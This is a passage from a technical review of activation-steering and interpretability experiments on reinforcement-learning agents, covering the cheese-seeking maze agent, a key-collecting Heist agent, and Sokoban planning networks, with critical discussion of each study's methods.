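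These averages are hard to judge because the paper does not give the equivalent figure for the unedited agent. The unedited mouse tends to walk from the bottom left to the top right, so squares on or near that route have high scores without any edit, as a heatmap of the unedited scores shows. The appendix also compares the scores with and without an edit to the seven most effective channels, as the ratio of each target's edited score to its unedited one. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance from the usual route, so the edit helped even for remote targets. But the edited score fell steeply, from roughly 0.9 for targets on the route to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it.

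Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other mechanisms for seeking cheese, outside the eleven channels. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate those mechanisms, because real cheese also affects the eleven channels differently from the edit. It produces a natural pattern with the usual size and shape in each channel, whereas the edit writes one number into each channel and uses the same strength for all. Some of the shortfall may come from this difference. Copying the eleven channels from a run with cheese on the target square and computing the same score would help to separate the two explanations.

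### The cheese vector

Overwriting activations requires someone to find the right channels first. A difference vector does not. Mini and colleagues computed one from the same maze with and without the cheese, both times with the mouse at the start:

v = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start)

They did this once for each maze and then subtracted the vector at every step, wherever the mouse was.

At the starting square this is trivial, because subtracting v gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Elsewhere it is not. Let c(p) be the difference that the cheese makes to the layer when the mouse is at square p, so that v = c(start). Then subtracting v at square p gives

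h(cheese, p) − v = h(no cheese, p) + [c(p) − c(start)]

The edit is equivalent to hiding the cheese only if the bracket is close to zero, meaning the cheese affects the layer in the same way wherever the mouse is. This is a reasonable approximation for a layer halfway through a convolutional network, because each activation there depends on a limited part of the image. The approximation should be worst when the mouse is close to the cheese.

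Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did not change this likelihood. As a control, Mini and colleagues added random numbers of similar size to the layer. This made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent but did not turn it away from the cheese, so the subtraction did not work merely by disturbing the network.

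One member of the team suggested that subtracting the vector blinds the agent to cheese in one place by signaling that nothing is there. Adding the vector would signal that cheese is definitely there, which would add no information if the network had already detected it. The researchers checked two further predictions of this hypothesis.

A vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The vector from the maze with random seed 0 also made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, where the cheese is in the same position, but it had no effect in maze 3. Mini and colleagues report that the transfer works if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

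The edited agent should also behave like an unedited agent in a maze without cheese. It did in mazes 0 and 12, but its behavior clearly differed in maze 7. Local blindness is therefore a good approximation but not a complete explanation. It is narrower than the blindness Hilton and colleagues produced in CoinRun, where removing a direction from the weights affected the agent's response to buzzsaws anywhere on the screen.

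The method also worked in nearly all of the other fourteen networks. Turner, who supervised the project, had predicted with 80% probability that it would visibly work in at least seven of them. Network 1 did not pursue cheese, so there was nothing to remove, and network 2 went towards cheese so rarely that the result was ambiguous. Each network needed its own vector, but the method of computing it carried over from one training run to another.

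### The top-right vector

Turner's second vector came from a chance observation. A colleague had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the highest reachable square there was closer to the extreme corner of the grid. So Turner edited a maze to add a corridor leading to that corner, and took the difference with the mouse at the start:

v = h(maze with the corridor, start) − h(original maze, start)

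The formula in the paper's main text reverses this order, but the appendix and Turner's account both use the order given here.

Adding the vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, even in mazes where it normally stopped in a dead end short of the corner. In maze 0, half the vector had a minor effect and the full vector a strong one. Multiplying the vector by 5 had little further effect, and multiplying it by 20 tended to send the mouse down or left. In some small mazes, the vector had no effect at any square. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, whereas the cheese vector had an effect when subtracted but not when added. Turner could not explain this difference.

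This vector also transferred between mazes, and the transfer depended less on their layout. The vector from maze 0 worked well in maze 2, but in maze 28 it pushed the mouse up and then right, not quite to the corner. A vector from the small maze 1 had a stranger effect in the much larger maze 60, where the mouse walked competently to the middle.

Turner then subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two effects roughly added up. The evidence for this is a set of example mazes, without a success rate over a larger sample. The result was unexpected because the network has many nonlinear steps between the edited layer and the output, and it was not trained to handle such additions. Turner's team soon applied the same kind of arithmetic to language models.

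### Where the corner wins

The cheese channels mark the cheese even when the mouse goes to the corner, so a preference for the corner must override that signal later in the network. A follow-up project on the same agent examined the last convolutional layer. It used two mazes that differed by a single wall, chosen so that the route to the cheese began upwards in one and to the right in the other. The project then searched for the channels whose activations differed most between the two mazes.

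Channel 121 stood out because its activations summed to around 35 when the path to the cheese led up, and usually to less than 11 when it led elsewhere. On random mazes with the cheese in the training region, a sum above 30 meant the cheese was almost certainly up. With the cheese outside that region, the channel often had a high value when the path to the *corner* led up. The mouse went up in about 95% of these cases regardless, and usually missed the cheese.

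Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right. At decision squares where its sum was above 30, the mouse went right 98% of the time in both kinds of maze. In mazes like those in training, this always took it towards the cheese. In the other mazes, it led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%. These channels thus represent a move, and the later layers process it the same way whether or not it leads to the cheese. Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner in the training-like mazes, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

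Setting channel 121 to zero raised the agent's rate of finding the cheese from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is less convincing as evidence that the edit repaired the agent's goal, because any edit that makes upward moves less likely should help in these mazes, even if the channel has no special connection with the corner. Other channels carry similar information. In one maze, setting sixteen of them to zero changed the action probabilities considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

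Together with the patching results, this places the source of the misgeneralization between the middle layer, where the cheese's position is available, and the last convolutional layer, where "up" and "right" often point to the corner. Nobody has traced how the network turns the cheese's position into those directions.

### An edited goal or an edited view of the maze

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as using an "internal motivational API", a set of controls for the agent's goals. They think the network has learned several goals, and that the situation determines how strongly each one influences its behaviour. They had expected this based on shard theory, the idea that reinforcement learning produces a collection of such influences instead of a single objective. One reader of the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, when it might just encode the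 agent's belief about where the cheese is.

The disagreement is partly about words. The researchers replied that a motivation must be made of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, which is normally wherever the cheese is. Under this definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way to change its motivation.

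But the two readings also suggest different results. An edit to a goal should change how the agent weighs the cheese against the corner, while an edit to perception should change only the information that goes into that weighing. By this standard, most of the evidence on the cheese edits favours perception. The cheese vector works only for cheese in about the same place, it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it does not make the mouse seek cheese more strongly. When the researchers planted a false peak in channel 55, the mouse treated it much as it treats real cheese, going to it when it was near the usual route and often ignoring it when it was far away. If the edit had installed "go here" as a goal, distance should have mattered less.

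Maze 7 and network 14 fit less neatly. In network 14, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse weakly avoid the cheese, which it would have no reason to do if it could not detect the cheese. Turner suspected that the full vector was too strong for that network. The researchers also argue that channels 55 and 42 start separate computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, the goal is in those later computations, and the channels are their input.

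The top-right vector is the better candidate for an edited goal. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it, which would explain why the vector works in mazes with different walls. But the vector came from adding a corridor to the maze, so it may equally make the later layers respond as if a corridor were there. This would explain why subtracting the vector failed, because removing a corridor that does not exist should do nothing, just as adding cheese that the network has already detected does nothing. It would also explain why the vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large one, since the small maze sits inside a padded frame and its top-right corner is nearer the middle of the image. A general goal of reaching the top right should not have sent the mouse to the middle.

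Another reader proposed testing the perception account by repeating the cheese subtraction at other layers. Subtracting at the pixel level would delete the cheese from the picture. If the account is right, the subtraction should keep working through the layers that decode the image and stop working where the network begins to choose a route.

The claim that the agent has several context-dependent goals rests more on its unedited behaviour, which supports it reasonably well. The agent can reach either destination competently, and measurements of the maze predict which one it will choose. But a single rule that gives cheese less weight the farther it lies from the corner would produce the same regression. The experiments do not distinguish two competing goals from one goal weighted this way.

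This matters little for moving the mouse, but it matters more for applying the method to other agents. The reader who had asked about beliefs doubted that editing them would reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans, since the same belief can lead such an agent to very different actions. The researchers agreed, and said they were more interested in how training forms goals than in redirecting advanced systems this way. In the maze, there is only one useful thing to do with cheese, so changing where the network represents the cheese as being is often enough to redirect the mouse.

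## Switching targets in an agent that collects keys

The maze agent looked for only one kind of object. An agent with several targets must also choose which to pursue first, and an edit that changed this choice would come closer to changing a goal than inserting a false piece of cheese does. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, online by April 2026, summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis on such an agent, supervised by Jonathan Shock. Its author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, describes a degree with Shock on the inner workings of reinforcement-learning models.

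The thesis covers one game, and most of its results come from one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The main pattern also appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed from one checkpoint to the next.

### Three keys and a gem

Heist belongs to Procgen, the same family of randomly generated games as CoinRun and the cheese maze. The agent walks through a maze to reach a gem, and up to three locked doors block its path. Each lock needs a key of the same colour, and the layout forces the agent to collect the blue key first, then the green one, then the red one. The simplest levels have no keys or locks.

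The author trained a network with five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze agent, following the design that Hilton and colleagues used for CoinRun. Most of the reported results concern four of these layers, called conv1a, conv2a, conv3a and conv4a in order from input to output. Three dense layers, fc1 to fc3, follow the convolutional layers. The small network could not learn the game from a few hundred fixed levels, so the author trained it on an unlimited supply of levels. After about 800 million steps, it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of a maximum of 10.

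The author first studied how the agent chooses among targets and found that efficiency had little to do with it. Even in a maze without locks, where keys are useless and the agent could walk straight to the gem, it took the blue key first about 93% of the time. The agent seems to have learned the order of the targets itself, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right, although here the result is only a detour.

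### The same channels for every target

To see how the network represents its target, the author used matched runs in a T-shaped maze, with the agent starting at the base and one object at the end of an arm. At each step of a run, the network processed four versions of the image, identical except that the object was the blue key, green key, red key or gem. The agent's path was the same in all four, so any difference in the activations had to come from the object.

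The author averaged each channel over all its positions and plotted the result over the run. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four objects, and the four curves for a channel ran roughly parallel at different heights. For example, if a channel averages −6, −5, −3 and −2 over four steps with the blue key, and −4, −3, −1 and 0 with the green key, the two series always differ by 2, so their correlation is exactly 1 and only the gap distinguishes the keys. In the real network, the correlations averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

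These correlations are less informative than they look, because the four images share the walls and the agent's position. Much of the rise and fall in the curves would be the same however the network treated the object. The gaps between the curves are better evidence that activation size depends on the target. But an average over a whole channel doesn't show whether a gap comes from a small shift everywhere or a large change around the object.

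The network apparently detects objects separately before merging the signals. In the early layer conv1a, the author found five channels that each detected the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five for the red key and three for the gem. The author suggests that an agent with several goals reuses channels, whereas the single-goal maze agent had dedicated cheese channels. That may be right, but the two networks also differ in depth, game and training levels. The five-layer design alone does not force sharing, since the CoinRun network had fairly separate features for different hazards in its third layer.

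Linear probes gave a picture of the order in which the network works. The author trained them to read the current target and the direction in which to move:

| Layer | Target read correctly | Direction read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 20% | 25% |
| conv2a | 97% | 43% |
| conv3a | 99% | 64% |
| conv4a | 98% | 52% |
| fc1 | 88% | 63% |
| fc2 | 77% | 67% |
| fc3 | 20% | 21% |

The author interprets the results to mean that the convolutional layers identify the goal and the dense layers turn it into movement, which would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the target without spoiling navigation. The probes are only weak evidence for this, because the agent collects keys in a fixed order in an ordinary level. The keys still on the board therefore determine the current target, and a probe could score 99% by checking which ones are left. The chance-level result in the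 last row is also odd. If fc3 produces the action scores, as the author's description implies, the agent's direction should be easy to read there, so there may be a problem with the probe or its labels.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the size of the activations distinguishes the targets, shifting all of them might switch the target. The author tried the simplest possible version, which adds the same constant c to every activation in a layer:

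h′ = h + c(1, 1, …, 1)

This is ordinary vector addition, except that the vector requires no probe or matched inputs. The test maze was a cross with one object in each of its four arms and no locks. The author shuffled the objects among the arms from trial to trial and tried a range of constants:

| Layer | Constant added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of runs |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key first in 94% |
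| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key first in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key first in 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem first in 12.2% |

The switch to green is the most impressive result in the thesis. The green key could be in any arm, so the agent still had to find it and walk to it, and the edit cannot have worked by pushing the agent in one direction. Large constants made the agent more likely to collect nothing, but it could usually still navigate.

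The method is hard to use because the author had to find the useful constants by trial and error, and they follow no simple rule. Red needed a negative constant in conv4a but a positive one in conv2a, where an offset about a nineteenth as large was enough. The author therefore calls the steering "somewhat unprincipled".

The percentages are the highest points of a sweep, and the summary doesn't give the number of trials. Picking the best of many noisy rates tends to overstate the effect. This could hardly explain a change from 93% blue to 94% green, but it makes the comparison between 52% and 75% for red less certain. The summary also reports no control with a random vector of the same length, so it is unclear whether the uniform shift is special or whether many large edits would switch the agent from its usual first choice to the next.

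There is some evidence against the second possibility. The author tried many other ways of steering, including the difference vectors that had worked on the maze agent, and found them all far less effective at choosing a target. The summary has no figures for these attempts.

Edits early in the network were the most effective at sending the agent to the gem first. The best constant in conv1a did so in 50% of runs, compared with about 12% in conv2a and 3% in conv4a. The author suggests that an early edit acts before the network combines its information about targets, and so bypasses the learned order. Another possible explanation is that shifting conv1a disrupts its key detectors, leaving the gem as the object the agent recognises best. Testing whether the agent still collects keys under the same edit in a maze without a gem would help to distinguish between these explanations.

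### Negative values as marks on the maze

To find out why activation size depends on the target, the author then tracked activations through whole episodes instead of comparing single images. Activations in several channels rose sharply each time the agent collected an object. These channels had strongly negative values along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around that object rose to nearly zero. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects.

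*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* calls this "spatial gating". On this account, a higher average means that the agent is further along, so adding a positive constant early in the game makes the layer resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The sizes are at least plausible, because if three keys accounted evenly for the rise of 11.8 in channel 18, each would contribute about 3.9, which is close to the +4.8 that switched the agent to green.

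This account explains the results for red less well. If higher activations mean a later stage, a larger positive constant in conv4a should take the agent past green to red. Instead, steering to red worked best with a negative constant, which should resemble a stage even earlier than the start. The author is unsure why and mentions a possible "wraparound effect". The author also says red is hard to steer to because the agent never collected it before the other keys in training. This may explain the low success rate, but not why the best constant was negative.

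The summary also describes the negative values both as suppressing the representation of future objectives and as marking regions worth visiting. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because removing the negative values from a region should make it more attractive under the first and less attractive under the second.

### Clamping parts of the maze to zero

The author made this edit in the cross maze. Here is an invented layout, with the agent (A) in the middle, the three keys (B, G, R) and the gem (M), next to the values in one channel before and after the edit:

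```
     maze               before                  after
       G                  -6                     -6
       .                  -7                     -7
 B  .  A  .  R     -8 -7  -5 -7 -6         0  0  -5  0  0
       .                  -7                      0
       M                  -6                      0
```

The edit does not change the maze, and the agent can still walk into any arm. Without edits, the agent heads for the blue key. When the values in three arms were clamped to zero, it went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests. This suggests that negative values mark places to visit rather than suppress them.

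To test whether the edit acts on objects or places, the author moved the objects among the arms and clamped a region again. The agent avoided the region whichever object was in it, so the edit acts on places. To use it to send the agent to the green key, a researcher has to know where the key is and close off the other arms. The constant offset doesn't require this, since with it the agent found the green key wherever the key was.

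The edit worked with only 13 of the layer's 32 channels, keeping the agent out of any clamped region in every test. The author found this set by removing channels from the edit one at a time for as long as it still worked. Dropping one more channel could lower the success rate by up to 25%. The procedure stops when no remaining channel can be removed, but a different order of removal might have left a different set.

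Clamping may simply prevent the agent from detecting part of the maze. Setting a region to zero may erase the evidence of a corridor and a key there, along with any mark that the region is still to be visited. An agent that detects nothing in three arms would also go to the fourth. Mini and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when subtracting the cheese vector made their agent ignore cheese. The 13-channel result narrows the edit but doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because those channels may carry both kinds of information. A stronger test would copy the negative values from an unvisited arm into one the agent has already cleared. If those values mark an arm as still to be visited, the agent should go back.

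### What sparse autoencoders added

A channel that responds to four objects might combine four separate features, one for each object, in superposition. The author expected an SAE to separate them, and trained five SAEs on conv3a and five on conv4a. Each SAE had four times as many learned directions as its layer had channels, and processed each grid position separately.

Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 99.6% of the agent's performance for conv4a and 102% for conv3a, where the slight improvement is probably noise. But the SAEs did not learn a separate feature for each target. Their features varied in strength between stages of the game just as the original channels did, and one feature could redirect the agent to several different objects. The author concludes that the network really does share its channels, and that this is not a side effect of packing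 too many features into too few coordinates.

The near-perfect reconstruction gives this conclusion less support than it might seem to. A layer with 32 channels gets 128 learned directions under this design, and 64 are enough to copy it exactly, with one direction for the positive part of each channel and one for the negative part:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

An SAE can therefore reproduce the layer perfectly and reveal nothing new about it. Only the penalty on using many directions at once discourages this, and the summary does not give the sparsity of the features. If the penalty was weak, the SAEs may have kept the original channels because that was the easiest solution. Agreement among the five SAEs does not rule this out, since the same solution would have been easiest for all of them. The result is better read as a failure to find separate features than as proof that none exist.

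### Values the network never produces

The author points out another weakness in the tests on individual SAE features and channels. In a maze with an object at the end of each arm, the author fixed one channel at one position to a chosen value and recorded where the agent went. Different ranges of values drew the agent to different objects, as one would expect if activation size encodes the target.

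But most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so the agent cannot be relying on them to choose a target in a normal game. The experiment shows that the later layers turn these extreme values into movement towards particular objects, but the network could normally represent those objects quite differently.

Another detail does not fit the gating account. The example given for this edit uses a high value, and the agent goes towards the location with that value, but places it has yet to visit normally have strongly negative values. Perhaps any conspicuous value attracts the agent, or perhaps the edit works through a different mechanism.

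Clamping to zero is better evidence because channels fall to near zero in normal play after the agent collects an object, so the later layers received each of these values during training. The combination of values may still be unusual, since the image still shows keys where the activations indicate that nothing is left to do.

The clamping results are good evidence that the agent uses the activations at a place to decide whether to go there. The author presents them as the stronger causal evidence that activation size encodes the target, but they cannot show that the agent uses activation size to tell a blue key from a green one, because clamping worked the same way for every object in the shuffled test. That claim still depends on the matched runs, which are correlational, and on the constant offset, which the author says may not act through the pathway the network normally uses to choose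 a target.

To test for coding by activation size, a researcher could record each channel's average just after the agent collects the blue key, then shift each channel to that average while the blue key is still in the maze. If the agent went to the green key, the case for such coding would be much stronger, because every channel would have an average that it reaches in ordinary play.

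## Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

The key-collecting agent took its targets in a learned order and had little need to plan far ahead. But in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. found that agents trained on Sokoban represent the boxes' routes many moves in advance, and tried to change those routes by editing the network. The edits usually worked on small levels designed for the purpose. On hard levels, most kinds of edit failed, but edits to a box's planned path worked about half the time.

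### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and tries to get every box onto a target, pushing a box by stepping into it. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. The standard levels have 8 × 8 squares inside an outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 point for placing a box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

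Both groups studied the deep repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer that keeps its activations for the next time it runs. These activations form a grid with one position for each square of the board. The DRC has three of these layers, with 32 channels each, and runs the whole stack three times before every action. Each run is called a "tick". An observation therefore goes through nine layers of computation before the agent acts, and the results carry over to the next step of the game. A small dense network then turns the last layer's activations into action probabilities and a value estimate.

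The DRC is model-free, which means that nothing in its design predicts the board after a move or compares sequences of moves. It still does better with more time before its first move. When Taufeeque and colleagues made their agent stand still for its first six steps, 6.9% of levels went from failure to success and 2.2% went from success to failure.

The agent also gains time on its own by walking in a circle before it touches a box. Most of these detours start in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a detour with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Walking in circles loses the agent points, so training must have favoured it for some benefit, probably that the network's plan improves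 in the meantime.

### Two maps of future movement

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two labels for each square. The first is the box label described earlier, which gives the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square. The second gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Either label can also be "never".

Each probe used only the 32 activations at the square in question. Giving it the surrounding 3 × 3 patch hardly improved its predictions, although the larger patch helped a probe on the raw board a good deal. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square at that square, so a researcher can edit that part of the plan in one place.

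The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Mistakes were more common in the agent's path than in the boxes' paths, and the network later corrected most of them. The predictions matched the agent's later behaviour better when the agent had extra ticks before its first move. The similar box probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on hard levels was over 90% accurate 50 steps ahead.

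### Forcing the longer route

To find out whether the agent uses these maps, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent takes the short route by default, and the edit tries to make it take the long one. Here is an invented example, where the agent (A) has to reach a room (R) that contains the boxes and targets:

```
 A  x  x  x  R
 d  #  #  #  .
 .  .  .  .  .
```

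At each step, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the activations at every square marked x. They also added the vector for a downward move at d, the first square of the long route, until the agent stepped there. They left the rest of the long route for the network to plan. In a second set of levels, they applied the same idea to a box that the agent could push to its target by a short or a long route.

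There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers used random vectors of similar length. The table gives the average success rates over five probes or five random sets, with the standard deviation for the random ones:

| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
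|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The trained vectors did better than random ones at every layer, but the random vectors changed the agent's route uncomfortably often. At layer 3, the spread across the five random sets implies that at least one sent the agent the long way in over two-thirds of levels. This is less surprising because most of the edit disturbs the short route. If a random vector makes the plan there incoherent, the agent may have only the long route left.

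The result for box routes at layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. At layer 1, the trained vectors beat the random ones on box routes by less than twice the spread in the random vectors' results.

In the published examples, the probes also decoded a plan along the long route after four steps with the edit. This result is nearly guaranteed at the edited squares, because the edit adds the same vectors that the probes measure. The arrows on the remaining squares are more informative, because the network produced that part of the plan itself.

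### The smallest edit that reaches a chosen score

Adding a fixed vector raises a probe's score by the same amount whatever the score was before, which may be too little at one square and too much at another. Taufeeque and colleagues instead chose a score α and looked for the closest activations that reach it:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to h′ · p ≥ α

where h is the original activation vector, h′ the edited one and p the probe's vector.

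Any change to h has a part along p and a part perpendicular to p. The perpendicular part makes the change longer without affecting the score, so the smallest edit has none, and h′ = h + kp for some number k. Its score is

h′ · p = h · p + k‖p‖²

Setting this equal to α gives k = (α − h · p)/‖p‖². If the score is already high enough, the smallest edit is no edit at all. Both cases fit in one formula:

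h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p)/‖p‖²

Take h = (2, 1), p = (1, 2) and a target score of 14. The score starts at 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and ‖p‖² is 1 + 4 = 5, so k = (14 − 4)/5 = 2. The edited vector is

h′ = (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 5)

and its score is 4 + 10 = 14, as required. The edit has a length of about 4.5. Reaching the same score through the second channel alone would take a change of 5, and through the first channel alone a change of 10. Adding p once, as Bush and colleagues did, would give (3, 3) and a score of only 9.

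For probes with several possible answers, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other answers to 0. For example, to send a box up from a square, they raised the score for "up" to α and set the scores for "down", "left", "right" and "never" to 0.

Even the smallest edit can produce off-distribution activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a high α could make the agent act at random, while a low α had no effect, so they tried several values for each probe and kept the best.

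### Prediction and control on hard levels

They then tested the edits on hard levels, the ones that earlier trained agents had failed to solve. Here the agent was in the middle of a difficult puzzle, and the alternative move was often a bad one. The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended:

| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
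| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the agent's direction has the same weakness as the next-box probe: it predicts well but gives little control.

The best-case column uses a looser measure. Edits meant to make the agent push a box against a wall often failed if the box would have to come off the wall again later. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious deadlock.

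Three attempts will succeed more often than one even if deadlocks have nothing to do with it. If each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in

1 − 0.507³ = 87%

of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% that the researchers observed. The same calculation gives 19.8% for the agent's direction, 15.6% for the next box and 13.2% for the next target, all close to the figures in the table. The best-case results are therefore what one would expect from simply trying three times. The agent may well avoid deadlocks, but the rise from 49.3% to 82.5% is not evidence for it, and the average is the better guide to how reliably an edit works.

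Taufeeque and colleagues report no random-vector control alongside these figures. The weak results for three of the probes partly make up for this, since they suggest that disturbing the network with similar edits is not enough to redirect the agent.

The results for the agent's direction differ most from those of the earlier experiments, in which edits to the agent's path succeeded in over 90% of levels. In those experiments, Bush and colleagues blocked every square of the short route and chose levels where the alternative also led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, on levels where leaving the plan could ruin the puzzle. Their edits to the agent's direction did work in a simple level with two equally good paths, where an edit on the first step was enough to commit the agent to one path. The direction of a box seems to take priority over the agent's own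 direction, which seems to matter mainly when the boxes' directions don't determine the agent's path.

### Why the agent returns to its own plan

The agent may abandon an imposed plan once the editing stops. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to impose a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed that route while the edits lasted, but after they stopped it computed a shorter one and took it. They report that this happens in most cases where the imposed plan is worse than one the agent can find.

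The plan in the network's memory can change at every tick, because the layers combine the stored activations with the current board. The board still shows the same boxes, targets and walls that produced the original plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that traces of the old plan in the unedited squares also help to restore it. These traces may also explain some of the failed edits.

In the levels with two routes, Bush and colleagues avoided the problem by repeating the "never" edit at every step. This keeps the agent on the long route, but it is closer to continually blocking the short route than to giving the agent a new plan. A lasting change would probably require editing the whole route consistently, or editing the weights that produce it.

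### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the weights build the plan. They examined all 96 channels of the same network and found that they could read the plan without probes. In many channels, a high activation at a square means a box there will go in a particular direction, such as right. Others do the same for the agent, or combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels "path channels". The remaining 37 mainly represent the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

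Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. Both are useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The later move stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done, then appears in a short-term channel.

The plan grows from both ends. Here is a simplified, invented corridor, with a box (B), a target (T) and the activity of a "push right" channel:

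```
 board          B  .  .  .  .  T
 at first       +  .  .  .  +  .
 then           +  +  .  +  +  .
 finally        +  +  +  +  +  .
```

Weights that respond to boxes and targets start a route at both ends. Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, extend it by copying the activity to the next square, either forward in the channel's direction or backward from the target. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

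Several edits support this description. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally disappears from the plan within a few steps. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In another test, they found planned moves that faded next to a square with a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

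To test whether the path channels store the plan between steps, the researchers erased each channel's stored value and let the network recompute it from the current observation. This is milder than holding the channel at zero, because it removes only the information carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of the difference comes from the number of channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. The smaller loss from erasing the non-path channels shows that the division between the groups is not exact.

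### Control near the output

The same paper reports how often edits to each group of channels produced a different action that the researchers had chosen. The last two rows are the earlier probe results:

| What was edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
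| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for box direction | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent direction | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores provide little evidence about planning. The network first works out the boxes' paths, passes them to the channels for the agent's movement, and extracts the next move at the agent's square. It then copies that move across the grid as input to the dense layers. An edit at the end of this chain overrides a decision the network has already made. Any agent must represent its next action somewhere near its output, whether or not it has a plan. Changing that representation should change the action, but it can leave the plan for later steps unchanged.

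The box-movement score is more informative because those channels come earlier in the chain. But it too counts only the next action, so it does not show that the agent carried out a new plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from these scores that the earlier probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The box scores do not support so strong a conclusion. The probe figures in the table are best-case ones, and the channel scores likewise count a success if any alternative action worked. On this measure the channels lead by 3.8 points, with overlapping error ranges. The tests also seem to have used levels of different difficulty. For the agent's movement, the gap between 53.2% and 20.7% is much harder to dismiss. The channels' score there might have been even higher if the researchers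 had excluded moments when the agent was pushing a box, since these channels matter only when it is not.

### Strengthening the plan on larger boards

Hilton and colleagues asked whether editing a network could improve it, and the DRC gives a modest example. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the dense layers after them cannot, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the dense layers with a small probe that reads the next action. On medium-difficulty 10 × 10 levels, the probe chose the same action as the original network 77.9% of the time.

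The modified agent solved some much larger levels, but it failed when a box had to travel very far. In zigzag levels, where the route runs up and down a series of lanes, it succeeded on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones. It failed because the activity in its path channels faded as the route grew. On a 40 × 40 board, the network could not extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares.

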